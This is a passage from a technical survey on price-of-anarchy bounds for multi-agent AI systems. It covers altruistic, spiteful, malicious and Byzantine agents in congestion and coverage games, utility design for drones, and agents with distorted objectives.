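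At α = 1, every agent aims to minimize the total cost, so the whole loss comes from a failure to coordinate. Making every AI agent care about total welfare would therefore not give a good worst-case guarantee in these games. The agents would also need a way to change their strategies together, or a good starting point.

The guarantee does not deteriorate this way in valid utility games, but altruism does not improve it either. Each agent's payoff is already at least what it adds to welfare. Giving weight to total welfare also rewards the agent for what it adds, and the proof of the one-half guarantee still works for every α. A two-player game shows why the guarantee does not improve. Welfare is the number of sites in use. Player 1 must choose site 1 or site 2 and earns 1 either way. Player 2 can stay out or use site 1, and it earns 1 only if it uses site 1 while player 1 is at site 2. If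 player 1 is at site 1 and player 2 stays out, welfare is 1, and neither player can change anyone's payoff by switching alone. The optimum is 2, so even fully altruistic agents can be stuck at half of it.

In symmetric single-resource games, the ratio falls from 4/3 to 1 as agents give more weight to total welfare, but only for equilibria in which each agent chooses a definite action. Suppose that ten agents each choose one of ten identical servers at random, and that an agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. An agent shares its server with 0.9 others on average, so its expected cost is 1.9 instead of the optimal 1. When the others randomise, every server gives an agent the same expected cost and the same expected total cost across all agents. It therefore has no reason to switch at any α, and greater altruism may not improve the outcome. As the numbers of agents and servers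 grow together, the ratio approaches 2.

Kleer and Schäfer proved that if full altruists reach the optimum at every equilibrium of a class of congestion games with costs of the form ax + b, then the price of anarchy for that class never rises as α goes from 0 to 1. This covers networks of links joined in series and in parallel, if everyone travels between the same two points. On other networks, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), even if everyone has the same origin and destination. A designer could therefore test the case of full alignment first and rely on partial alignment only if every equilibrium in that case is optimal.

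Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite*, finds that a group of altruists can end up worse off than a selfish group only if the equilibria involved are unstable. This result seems to apply best to an equilibrium that shifts gradually as α changes, and less well to a comparison between separate equilibria. For example, if facility B costs 19 instead of 20, an agent with α = 1/2 that moved alone would save 0.9 and cost the others 1.9. It therefore strictly prefers to stay, even if the others have a very small chance of leaving by mistake. The group pays 19, while selfish agents would pay 1.

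### Large numbers of small agents

Altruism gives a much better guarantee in routing games with nonatomic drivers. *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (Chen and Kempe, 2008) studies drivers who each minimize their own delay plus β times the delay they add for others, so β plays the same role as α here. If every driver's β is at least some b > 0, the price of anarchy is at most 1/b on any network. This guarantee, which selfish drivers lack, requires only that the total travel time on each road be a convex function of its traffic, meaning that each additional driver adds at least as much to the total as the one before.

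When all drivers have the same weight α, the proof is short. Build up the traffic on each road one driver at a time, and for each new driver add the delay on the road plus α times the extra delay for the drivers already there. Call the grand total Φ. At full weight the second part would make Φ equal to the total travel time C, so at weight α it lies between αC and C. An equilibrium f minimises Φ over all possible traffic patterns, including the optimal pattern o. Therefore

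C(f) ≤ Φ(f)/α ≤ Φ(o)/α ≤ C(o)/α.

The middle step does not carry over to atomic agents. The atomic congestion and cost-sharing games above also have a potential, but their agents move in indivisible steps and can stop at a point that is only a local minimum. With nonatomic drivers and convex total delays, every local minimum is also the global minimum. This depends on convexity as well as on the agents being nonatomic. The cost of a shared facility is not convex, because the first user adds all of it and later users add nothing.

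What altruism means also depends on the size of each agent. A driver who is a negligible share of traffic has no measurable effect on total travel time, so giving weight to that total would not influence the driver's choice. The model instead uses the rate at which total travel time rises with traffic. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person who asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, rather than whether one more car makes a difference.

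On Pigou's original roads, drivers with α = 1/2 act as if the short road took 1.5x hours. Two thirds of them use it, and the average journey takes 7/9 of an hour, about 4 per cent above the optimum. The worst case for this α occurs when the long road takes an hour and a half. All drivers then choose the short road and take an hour, while the best possible average is 15/16 of an hour, so the ratio is 1.07. In general, the price of anarchy for delays of the form ax + b is 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. The worst ratio falls further when delays are steeper. For polynomial delays of degree at most 10, it falls from about 3.5 for selfish drivers to 1.15 for drivers with α = 1/2.

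With some delay functions, the ratio comes close to the 1/α limit. Suppose that the short road takes no time until 99 per cent of drivers use it, and that the delay then rises steeply, as 100 − 99/x hours at a share x, to one hour when everyone does. When the road is full, extra traffic adds to the other drivers' travel time at a rate of 99 hours per unit, so a driver with α = 1/2 perceives a delay of 1 + 99/2 = 50.5 hours. If the long road takes 50.5 hours, everyone stays on the short one and the average is one hour. Sending 1 per cent of drivers the long way would cut the average to 0.505 hours, so the ratio is 1.98, just below the limit of 2. Chen and colleagues write that polynomials of ever higher degree also approach 1/α, but their formula levels off at 1/(α(1 − ln α)), or about 1.18 for α = 1/2.

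### Spiteful agents

An agent with a negative α is willing to accept some loss to make others worse off. An AI agent could have such an objective if its developer rewarded it for beating competitors rather than for its own results.

Mild spite improves the worst-case guarantee in atomic congestion games. In the original three-player game, a player who leaves the bad equilibrium keeps its own cost at 5 and adds 1 to the others' costs. A selfish player is therefore indifferent and an altruist strictly prefers to stay, but a slightly spiteful player leaves, which in this game is the first step towards the optimum. Kleer and Schäfer showed that the formula (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) remains valid for negative α down to about −0.375, where the price of anarchy reaches its minimum of 2.155. At that α, the price of stability is 2.013, compared with 1.577 for selfish agents, so mild spite can rule out the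 best outcomes as well as the worst.

With more spite, the price of anarchy rises again, without limit, as α approaches −1. At α = −1, an agent gains as much from delaying others as it loses from its own delay. Suppose a hundred agents share one server while ninety-nine identical servers stand idle, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. Each agent has a cost of 100 and adds a total of 99 to the others' costs, so it perceives a net cost of 1, the same as on an empty server. No agent gains by moving, so they can all stay, at a total cost a hundred times the optimum.

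Kleer and Schäfer left the exact ratio open for α between −1 and −0.375. Chandan and colleagues later computed it for games with 20 agents by solving linear programs. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) proved an upper bound for strongly spiteful agents, which settles the remaining cases for costs of the form ax + b.

Auctions give another reason to specify whose benefit counts. Chen and colleagues cite work by Brandt and colleagues on sealed-bid auctions in which a bidder's objective falls as its rivals' profits rise. The seller's expected revenue increases with this spite, so bidders who aim to harm their rivals benefit the seller.

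Spite worsens the bound for nonatomic drivers. Chen and Kempe's formula for delays of the form ax + b also holds when α, the weight on total welfare, is negative, and the bound rises from 1.33 at α = 0 to 1.90 at α = −0.375 and 2.29 at α = −0.5. In the worst case for α = −0.5, the short road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and the long road always takes half an hour. Each driver perceives the short road's delay as x/2 hours, so everyone takes it and spends an hour on a trip that would take half an hour on the long road.

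## Populations in which only some agents serve the common good

Agents from different developers will probably not all have the same altruism weight. Self-driving cars that minimise total delay may share roads with people who minimise their own, and a large system may also contain a few faulty or hostile agents. Altruism can cause a new kind of harm in such a mixture, because selfish agents may take whatever the altruists give up.

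### Unequal weights

Chen and colleagues proved a bound for congestion games in which costs rise linearly with the number of users and the agents have different weights. If a is the highest weight and b the lowest, the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 2a + 2b)/(2 − a + 2b).

When the weights are equal, the bound is the formula from the previous section, which never exceeds 3. If some agents are fully altruistic and others fully selfish, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the bound is 7.

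Chen and colleagues gave matching examples only for equal weights, and their bound of 7 is too pessimistic. Their proof treats every agent that might join a resource as having weight a, and every agent that might leave it as having weight b. We can avoid this by keeping each agent's own weight αᵢ in the sum. As before, it is enough to study resources where each of the x users incurs a cost of x. At an equilibrium, the sum of x + αᵢ(x − 1) over agent i's current resources is at most the sum of x + 1 + αᵢx over its optimal ones. We then multiply this inequality by 3/(2 + αᵢ), which is 3/2 for a selfish agent and 1 for a full altruist, and add up the results for all agents.

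A resource with x users at the equilibrium and y at the optimum adds at least 3x²/2 to the left side if x ≥ 2, and at least 1 if x = 1. It adds at most (2x + 1)y to the right side if x ≥ 1, and at most 3y/2 if x = 0. In every case the right side minus the left is at most 3y² − x². Summing over the resources gives C(s) ≤ 3·C(o), so the price of anarchy is at most 3 for every mixture of weights between 0 and 1. Adding a selfish agent with a negligible cost to the worst game for full altruists gives a ratio just below 3, so no upper bound smaller than 3 holds for all mixtures.

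Altruists improve the guarantee in symmetric single-resource games. Chen and colleagues showed that if a share α of the agents is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) for equilibria in which no agent randomizes. The bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the agents are altruistic and 1 when all are. In these games, the resources that altruists use are not overcrowded, because some optimum puts at least as many agents on each of them as the equilibrium does. The waste comes from resources that only selfish agents use, and these account for a smaller share of the total cost when there are more altruists.

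### When altruists increase total delay

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) uses a perversity index to compare a mix of selfish and altruistic drivers with an entirely selfish population, a comparison the price of anarchy does not make. The index is the worst-case ratio, over a class of networks, of total delay in the mixed population to total delay if everyone were selfish. The drivers are nonatomic, and each is either selfish or fully altruistic. The networks are series-parallel, meaning they can be built by repeatedly joining links end to end or side by side.

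Let r be the selfish share of traffic. Let γ measure the steepness of the delays, as the largest ratio on any link between the cost that an altruist perceives and the actual delay. The perversity index is then

1 + (γ − 1)·min(r, 1 − r).

The harm is proportional to γ − 1, and γ is p + 1 for polynomial delays of degree p. The harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it falls to zero when all or none of it is, because a few altruists can waste only a little time and a few selfish drivers can take up only a little of the room that altruists leave.

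| Degree of the delays | All selfish, relative to the optimum | 10% altruists, relative to all selfish | 50% altruists, relative to all selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.4 | 3 |

With delays of degree 1, the worst harm from altruism exceeds the worst harm from selfishness whenever the altruistic share is between one third and two thirds. Steeper delays widen that range. The guarantee of 1/b from the previous section gives no useful bound here, because selfish drivers have a weight of zero.

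Brown's worst case needs only three parallel links. The first always takes 2 hours, the second takes 2x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and the third always takes 1 hour. Half the drivers can use only the first two links, and the other half can use all three.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take the second link, which then takes 1 hour, and the others take the third. Everyone travels for an hour, which is the best possible average. If the restricted drivers are altruists instead, they count the delay they cause on the second link, so they treat it as taking 4x hours. At x = 1/2 this is 2 hours, which makes them indifferent between the second link and the first. If they move to the first link, the selfish drivers can fill the second without travelling any longer. The altruists then travel for 2 hours and the selfish drivers still travel for 1, so the move saves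 nobody any time and raises the average to 1.5 hours.

This outcome does not depend on the tie. If the first link takes 1.9 hours, the only equilibrium has all the altruists on it and all the selfish drivers on the second link, and the average trip takes 1.45 hours.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that turning more selfish drivers into altruists never raises total delay. They too assume series-parallel networks, nonatomic drivers who are either selfish or fully altruistic, and convex delays, here polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The results are compatible because Hill and Brown add two assumptions about routes:

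- Selfish and altruistic drivers can use the same routes. Brown lets each group have its own set, and the three-link example depends on this.
- Every route that the links make possible is open to drivers. Brown allows some to be closed.

The need for the second assumption is less obvious. Suppose two copies of Pigou's roads are in a row, so that drivers choose at each stage between a road that takes x hours when x units of traffic use it and one that always takes an hour. There is also a bypass that takes 3 hours, and drivers may not take the fixed road at both stages. Two units of traffic have to cross. If all drivers are selfish, half take the variable road at the first stage and half at the second, and everyone needs 2 hours. If half are altruists, there is an equilibrium in which the selfish drivers take both variable roads, still in 2 hours, and the altruists take the bypass. Total delay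 rises from 4 to 5, as in Hill and Brown's example. If the forbidden route were open, the altruists could cross in 2 hours without delaying anyone.

Self-driving cars that may use only certain streets would violate the first assumption, so a planner could not rely on Hill and Brown's guarantee for such a fleet, even on a simple network.

### Who bears the harm

In both examples the altruists bear all of the extra delay. An externality theorem in *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2016) seems to explain why. On a series-parallel network, a group of drivers never has a higher cost at equilibrium than it would if all the traffic had that group's objective and routes. The theorem holds whatever the other drivers want.

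The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group is worse off than in the comparison case, where everyone is like them. Then every route used in the comparison case contains a link that is now busier. Some of these busier links form a minimal cut, a set of links that separates the origin from the destination and contains no unnecessary links. The traffic on the cut's links now adds up to more than the total traffic, so some drivers must cross the cut at least twice, which is impossible in a series-parallel network.

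If selfish and altruistic drivers can use the same routes, the comparison case for the selfish drivers is an all-selfish population. Selfish drivers are no worse off when others become altruists, so any increase in total delay must fall on the altruists. But Hill and Brown's theorem rules out such an increase under these conditions, at least for polynomial delays. The result about who would bear the harm therefore applies mainly where full altruism causes no harm.

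When the routes differ, the comparison case changes, and selfish drivers may be worse off. Suppose that one link takes 1 + x hours and another takes 3x hours. Half of the traffic is selfish and can use only the first link, while the other half can use both. If the flexible drivers are selfish too, they all take the second link, and everyone needs 1.5 hours. If they are altruists, a quarter of them move to the first link. The average falls to about 1.44 hours, but the selfish drivers now need 1.625. This is consistent with the externality theorem, whose comparison case puts everyone on the first link, where the trip takes 2 hours.

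The example also limits Brown's result. The proof uses a lemma that selfish drivers as a group never become worse off when others become altruists, but in this example they do. The proof therefore only works if selfish drivers can use every route that altruists can, as in the three-link network.

On networks that are not series-parallel, the guarantee weakens as the serial-parallel width grows. Meir and Parkes use this term for the largest number of links that lie on one route and also belong to one minimal cut. Series-parallel networks have a width of 1. If the width is k, a group's cost is at most what it would be if everyone were like that group and there were k times as much traffic.

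### Malicious and arbitrary agents

The externality theorem allows any objective, so it also covers drivers who want to cause delay. If all drivers on a series-parallel network can choose from the same routes, those who want to cause delay can harm selfish drivers no more than the same number of additional selfish drivers would.

Other networks lack this protection. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum* (2009) describes a set of parallel links with one extra route that runs through all of them. Suppose there are a hundred links, each taking x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. With no malicious traffic, drivers spread out evenly and take 0.01 hours. If 5 per cent of the traffic is malicious and takes the long route, it adds 0.05 to the load on every link, and the other drivers take 0.0595 hours, about six times as long. With more links, the ratio would be larger. Without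 the extra route, if the links have linear delays and one planner coordinates all the other drivers, a malicious share α multiplies those drivers' delay by at most 1 + α/2.

Researchers use the name "price of malice" for several measures of this damage. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) gives each player some probability of being malicious and defines a "price of Byzantine anarchy", the price of anarchy for a given expected number of malicious players. Its price of malice compares this with the ordinary price of anarchy, where no players are malicious. Meir and Parkes conclude that the price of malice is 0 on series-parallel networks, under a convention in which 0 means no additional harm. In *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, however, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou describe a "windfall of malice", in which the other drivers' delays fall after a malicious player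 takes control of part of the traffic.

In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) proved that valid utility games still guarantee half the best welfare (stated as a factor of 2) when any number of arbitrary, or "Byzantine", agents join, provided the other players have vanishing regret. A player has vanishing regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well on average as any fixed action would have done.

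The proof is nearly the same as for ordinary valid utility games. Let o be the best outcome the ordinary players could achieve by themselves, let s be what everyone does, including the arbitrary agents, and let o ∪ s contain all the items chosen in either outcome. As before, if each ordinary player alone switched to its part of o, the amounts they would earn add up to at least W(o ∪ s) − W(s). Extra items never lower welfare, so this is at least W(o) − W(s). The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives 2·W(s) ≥ W(o). For learning players, this bound holds on average over time.

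The step from W(o ∪ s) to W(o) fails if an agent can destroy value. A badly placed shop leaves people able to reach the other shops, but an agent that blocked the roads to them could reduce welfare to almost nothing. Blum and colleagues note that Byzantine players can make welfare arbitrarily bad in some games outside this class. The factor of 2 is reliable only if the system excludes AI agents that can delete data or disable a service.

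The welfare in the guarantee also includes what the arbitrary agents earn. If 99 of them start serving a city that had only one firm, and all 100 share the revenue equally, total welfare is unchanged, but the original firm keeps 1 per cent of it.

Agents that mean well but cannot see the others seem to do more damage than Byzantine ones. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) reports that when each agent chooses one item to cover, k agents who ignore the others lower the guaranteed share of optimal welfare from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1). Suppose that k such agents each choose between a common item worth 1 and a private item worth 1, while one ordinary agent can cover only the common item. If all of them choose the common item, welfare is 1 instead of k + 1. Blum and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because it compares welfare only with what the ordinary agent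 could have achieved alone, which is also 1, and does not count what the other k agents failed to contribute.

This worst case disappears if the private sites are worth slightly more than the common one, because the unsighted agents then choose them and the outcome is optimal. In the wider class of valid utility games, *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) shows that removing n − 1 of the observation links among n agents can lower the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/(n + 1). Careful design can limit the loss when communication fails. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) finds that the best payoff rule for agents who can all see one another remains almost optimal when some cannot.

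### One deviant among cooperative learners

Some learning algorithms are designed to reach the optimum itself. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, October 2026) examines "completely uncoupled" algorithms, in which each player uses only its own past actions and payoffs. In a well-known example, a contented player almost always repeats its action, a discontented one chooses at random, and high payoffs make contentment more likely. If everyone follows this algorithm, in the long run they spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total welfare. This holds in any interdependent game, one in which every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

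A single player who departs from the algorithm can undo this. If that player acts at random, the others never settle. If it always plays the same action, the result can be bad even when that action is part of the optimum. In one of Shah and Marden's three-player games, player 3 always plays its optimal action. Player 1 then gets 0 from its own optimal action and 0.1 from the alternative, whatever player 2 does, so it learns to choose the alternative. This lowers player 2's payoff from 0.9 to 0.1 and player 3's from 0.1 to 0, so total welfare falls from 1 to 0.2.

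No other completely uncoupled algorithm can avoid the problem in every interdependent game. Shah and Marden change the other players' payoffs in this example so that player 1's alternative action becomes the right one. Once player 3 is stuck, player 1's payoffs are the same in both versions, so no rule based on them can lead player 1 to the right action in both.

A self-interested player can also exploit cooperative learners. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0. If both players follow a completely uncoupled algorithm that maximises welfare, they cooperate. But one player can instead run the same algorithm on altered payoffs, replacing its 0.5 with 0.02 and its 0.8 with 0.9. Total welfare then appears to be 0.52 under mutual cooperation and 0.9 when that player defects alone, so the algorithm leads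 the pair to the second outcome. Shah and Marden use this kind of manipulation to prove that, for every such algorithm, there is a game in which some player has a reason to abandon it.

Blum and colleagues guarantee only half of the best welfare, but their guarantee holds for any number of deviants in the games it covers. A single deviant can make the cooperative algorithms fail, although they guarantee the best welfare when no agent deviates. Shah and Marden suggest that agents may need to communicate or coordinate to make cooperative learning robust, since an agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot detect a deviant.

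## Choosing agents' objectives to obtain the best guarantee

A designer who deploys many agents may be unable to tell each one what to do, because the group is too large or too spread out. The designer can still choose each agent's objective. Utility design means choosing these objectives so that the worst equilibrium is as good as possible. Learning algorithms can then bring the agents to an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy gives a lower bound on its welfare. The guarantees below are again shares of the best possible welfare.

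Giving agents some objectives that differ from welfare produces a better worst-case guarantee than giving every agent the welfare function itself.

### Drones that watch a wildfire

*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) uses the example of drones that monitor a wildfire. Each drone picks one area from those it can reach. Welfare is the total value of the areas that at least one drone watches, so a second drone in the same area adds nothing.

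The designer could set each drone's objective to total welfare or to the drone's marginal contribution, which is the amount by which welfare would fall without that drone. The two objectives differ only by the welfare the other drones would produce on their own, which the drone cannot change. They therefore have the same equilibria, and both guarantee at least half of the best possible welfare.

Suppose areas A and B are worth 1 each and area C is worth nothing. Drone 1 can watch A or B, and drone 2 can watch B or C. If drone 1 is at B and drone 2 is at C, welfare is 1. Drone 1 would gain nothing by moving to A, and drone 2 would add nothing by joining drone 1 at B, so this is an equilibrium. The optimum, with drone 1 at A and drone 2 at B, is worth 2.

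Now suppose two drones in the same area each receive half of its value. Drone 2 moves to B to earn 1/2. The move adds nothing to welfare, but it cuts drone 1's payoff to 1/2, so drone 1 leaves for A and the pair reaches the optimum.

But the payoff for sharing must not be too high. If two drones share an area worth 1 and each could watch an empty area worth 1/2 instead, a payoff of 1/2 each is enough to make both stay. Welfare is then 1, whereas it would be 1.5 if one of them moved.

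### The best payoff rule

A payoff rule f gives each of the j drones in an area a fraction f(j) of the area's value, with f(1) = 1. Assume f(j) is never negative and never rises with j. For n drones, let χ be the largest of (n − 1)·f(n) and the numbers j·f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to n − 1. Every equilibrium then achieves at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best possible welfare.

To prove this, let s be an equilibrium and o an optimum. No drone gains by switching alone to its area in o, so the payoffs that the drones would get from these switches add up to no more than their payoffs in s. Each area, with value v, contributes to these two sums as follows:

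- If only o covers the area, it adds at least v to the first sum, because a drone that switched there would be alone.
- If both cover it, with j drones there in s, it adds at least f(j + 1)·v to the first sum and j·f(j)·v to the second. The difference is at most χ·v. (If all n drones are already there, f(n) replaces f(j + 1).)
- If only s covers it, it adds j·f(j)·v to the second sum, which is at most (1 + χ)·v.

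The areas that only o covers are therefore worth at most χ times the value of the areas that both cover, plus (1 + χ) times the value of the areas that only s covers. Adding the value of the areas that both cover to each side gives W(o) ≤ (1 + χ)·W(s).

The best rule has the smallest χ. For three drones, the conditions are 1 − f(2) ≤ χ, 2f(2) − f(3) ≤ χ and 2f(3) ≤ χ. Finding the smallest χ is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. At the solution, all three conditions are equalities, which gives f(2) = 3/7, f(3) = 2/7 and χ = 4/7. The guarantee is 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

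*Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) solved this program for any number of agents. As the number grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. In the limit, the rule rewards each drone with 0.418 of an area's value when two share it, 0.254 when three do and 0.180 when four do. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that 1/(1 + χ) is the exact guarantee for every rule whose reward per drone never rises as more drones share an area. The guarantee for n drones is n/(2n − 1) if the rule splits each area's value equally. This is 2/3 for two drones, the best possible, but only 0.526 for ten.

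No rule that depends only on the number of drones in an area can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum for groups of every size. To see why, suppose areas A, B and C are worth 1 each. Drone 1 can watch only A, drone 2 can watch A or B, and drone 3 can watch B or C. Drones 1 and 2 are at A, and drone 3 is at B. Drone 2 would still share an area with one other drone if it moved to B, and drone 3 would still be alone if it moved to C. Neither gains by moving under any such rule, so the drones can stay at two thirds of the optimum. Gairing extended this construction to larger trees of areas, where the fraction falls to 1 − 1/e.

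Even a central planner could not guarantee more with a fast algorithm, unless P = NP. But the drones may take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Gairing proved that finding one is computationally hard if the areas can have arbitrary values. If the values are whole numbers with a modest total, a version of the rule that gives no reward beyond a fixed number of drones in an area gets close to 1 − 1/e in a reasonable number of moves.

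### A linear program for other problems

In many problems, a second agent does add something. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, let an area with j agents be worth v·w(j), where w is any positive function. They find the exact guarantee for a given payoff rule by searching for the problem on which it does worst:

1. Leave each agent only two actions, the one it takes in the worst equilibrium and the one it takes in the optimum. This does not change the ratio between the two outcomes.
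2. Scale the areas' values so that equilibrium welfare is 1, and look for the highest possible optimum.
3. Replace the agents' separate equilibrium conditions with their sum.
4. Sort the areas by how many agents use them only in the equilibrium, only in the optimum, or in both. Only the total value of each type of area matters, so these totals are the unknowns, and the goal and constraints are linear in them.

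The answer is exact, even though the third step might seem to admit outcomes that are not equilibria. Any solution can be turned into a symmetric game in which each agent's own equilibrium condition holds.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The payoff rule also enters this dual linearly, so the designer can treat f(1), …, f(n) as unknowns and solve for the best rule directly. The program has n + 1 unknowns and about 2n² constraints, regardless of the number of areas or actions.

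In the second part of the same work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) apply this method to ten vehicles that each have an 80 per cent chance of success at a target. The guarantee is 0.556 for marginal contributions, 0.568 for equal shares and 0.688 for the best rule.

Utility design helps much less when agents need to work together. If an area's value rises faster than the number of agents there, no design has a better guarantee than giving each agent an equal share of that value. Equal shares guarantee only n/w(n) of the best welfare, where n is the number of agents and w(k) is an area's value with k agents, scaled so that w(1) = 1. For ten agents and a value that grows with the square of their number, this is 10/100, or a tenth.

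### What ordinary smoothness misses

A designer who relied on the ordinary smoothness argument would choose the wrong rule for the drones. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that this argument cannot give a guarantee above 1/2 for covering problems, and that it gives its best bound for equal shares. But in large groups, equal shares actually guarantee only 1/2, whereas Gairing's rule guarantees 0.632.

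The ordinary proof is loose because it replaces the agents' total payoff at equilibrium with total welfare. Under Gairing's rule, two drones in the same area together receive only 84 per cent of its value, and three receive 76 per cent. The ordinary proof therefore overstates what the drones would give up by switching.

The refined condition that Chandan and colleagues proposed for costs keeps the actual payoffs. Its version for welfare is

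Σᵢ Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Πᵢ(s) + W(s) ≥ λ·W(o) − μ·W(s).

The area-by-area comparison above shows that this holds for the drones with λ = 1 and μ = χ, which gives a guarantee of λ/(1 + μ) = 1/(1 + χ). The comparison is valid at every outcome s, so the guarantee extends to coarse correlated equilibria. Chandan and colleagues proved that the refined condition gives the exact price of anarchy for a broad class of games in which agents share resources, including congestion games with tolls.

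### A better worst equilibrium can mean a worse best one

Suppose that two drones can both watch an area worth 1, and each also has a private area worth 0.49. If drones in the same area split its value equally, both choose the common area, since half of its value is more than 0.49. This is the only equilibrium, and its welfare is 1, while the optimum is 1.49. If each drone instead maximized its marginal contribution to welfare, the second drone would get 0 in the common area, so it would take its private one and the pair would reach the optimum.

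Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for payoff rules of this kind. The best equilibrium under a rule is guaranteed to achieve only a fraction of the optimum, equal to the smallest value of 1/(1 + (j − 1)·f(j)) over all j. Guaranteeing more than 1/2 of the optimum at every equilibrium requires a positive f(2), which means that even the best equilibrium may fall short of the optimum. The table shows the guarantees that hold for any number of drones.

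| Objective | Fraction paid to each of 1, 2, 3, 4 drones | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Each receives the total | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An intermediate rule | 1, 0.333, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gairing's rule | 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

No rule that guarantees 0.6 for the worst equilibrium can guarantee more than 0.75 for the best, and the intermediate rule reaches this limit. Equal shares give poor guarantees for both.

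Drones with more information can avoid the trade-off. In a scheme by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each drone finds the most valuable area open to it that no other drone is watching. It compares this area with the unwatched areas open to the drones it could displace, directly or through a chain of moves. If its own area is at least as valuable, it follows its marginal contribution, and otherwise it follows Gairing's rule. The worst equilibrium then achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and the best one is optimal. In the first example, drone 2 has only the worthless area C, while drone 1 could take A. Drone 2 therefore follows Gairing's rule and pushes drone 1 out of B.

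Without this information, the designer must decide whether a better worst case is worth the loss. In *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, Wesley and Brown (2026) generated 18,000 random covering problems with two to six agents that maximise their marginal contributions. The worst equilibrium achieved 95 per cent of the optimum on average and never less than 51.5 per cent. In almost half of the problems, all equilibria were equally good. In the rest, the worst one averaged 91 per cent. If real problems resemble these, raising the guarantee from 50 to 63 per cent may bring little benefit.

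Paccagnan and Marden found a larger benefit. They simulated 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and an 80 per cent chance of success. The lowest share of the optimum at any equilibrium was 0.715 for marginal contributions, 0.744 for equal shares and 0.802 for the best rule. The best rule also produced fewer poor results overall. But they looked only at the worst equilibrium of each problem, so they would have missed any loss at the best equilibrium.

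### What the designer must know and control

The designer must know how welfare depends on the number of drones in an area, but not which areas exist, what they are worth or which drones can reach them. With Gairing's limiting rule, the designer doesn't need to know the total number of drones either.

Suppose the designer uses Gairing's rule, but each extra drone in an area adds as much welfare as the first. Each of ten drones can watch either a common area, worth 1 per drone, or its own private area, worth 0.42. Once one drone is in the common area, a second would receive only 0.418 there, so the other nine stay in their private areas. Welfare is 4.78 out of a possible 10, below the guaranteed 63 per cent. If each drone's objective were its marginal contribution, which is 1 in the common area, all ten would go there and welfare would be optimal.

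A specially designed payoff rule has an advantage only if the agents can also see one another. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extended the linear program to agents with limited information and computed the best guarantee for covering problems with 15 agents. If even one agent cannot see the others, no payoff rule guarantees more than marginal contributions do.

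Finally, the full guarantee requires control over every agent's objective. If another operator's drones choose areas by a different criterion, all the drones together are guaranteed to achieve only at least 63 per cent of what the designer's drones could have achieved alone. This is similar to Blum and colleagues' guarantee for arbitrary agents.

When AI agents belong to different firms, there may be no single designer who can set their objectives, but a platform might influence them with charges and rebates. Chandan and colleagues use a similar linear program to find the best charges and rebates for congestion games. They add the charge to each user's delay, so their result assumes that all agents trade time for money at the same known rate.

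## Agents that act on a distorted version of human welfare

The payoff rules in the previous section differ from welfare on purpose, but an agent's objective can also differ from it by mistake, because its designer estimated a cost badly or left one out. If the error is at most a fixed percentage of the agent's own cost in every outcome, the price of anarchy rises, but the bound does not depend on the number of agents. An error that is a small percentage of total welfare can do more harm as the number of agents grows. If the objective omits something people value, the welfare loss can be unlimited.

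### Errors in proportion to an agent's own cost

Let Cᵢ(s) be the true cost to agent i's principal, and let the social cost C(s) be the sum of these costs. The agent acts on a perceived cost Ĉᵢ(s). Suppose that in every outcome it overestimates the true cost by a share of at most δ:

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Ĉᵢ(s) ≤ (1 + δ)·Cᵢ(s).

Let s be an equilibrium for the perceived costs and let o be the outcome with the lowest true cost. Then

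Cᵢ(s) ≤ Ĉᵢ(s) ≤ Ĉᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (1 + δ)·Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The agent might be able to lower its true cost by switching to oᵢ, but only to 1/(1 + δ) of its current level at best. Adding up over all agents and applying Roughgarden's smoothness condition gives C(s) ≤ (1 + δ)·[λ·C(o) + μ·C(s)], and therefore

C(s)/C(o) ≤ (1 + δ)λ / (1 − (1 + δ)μ),

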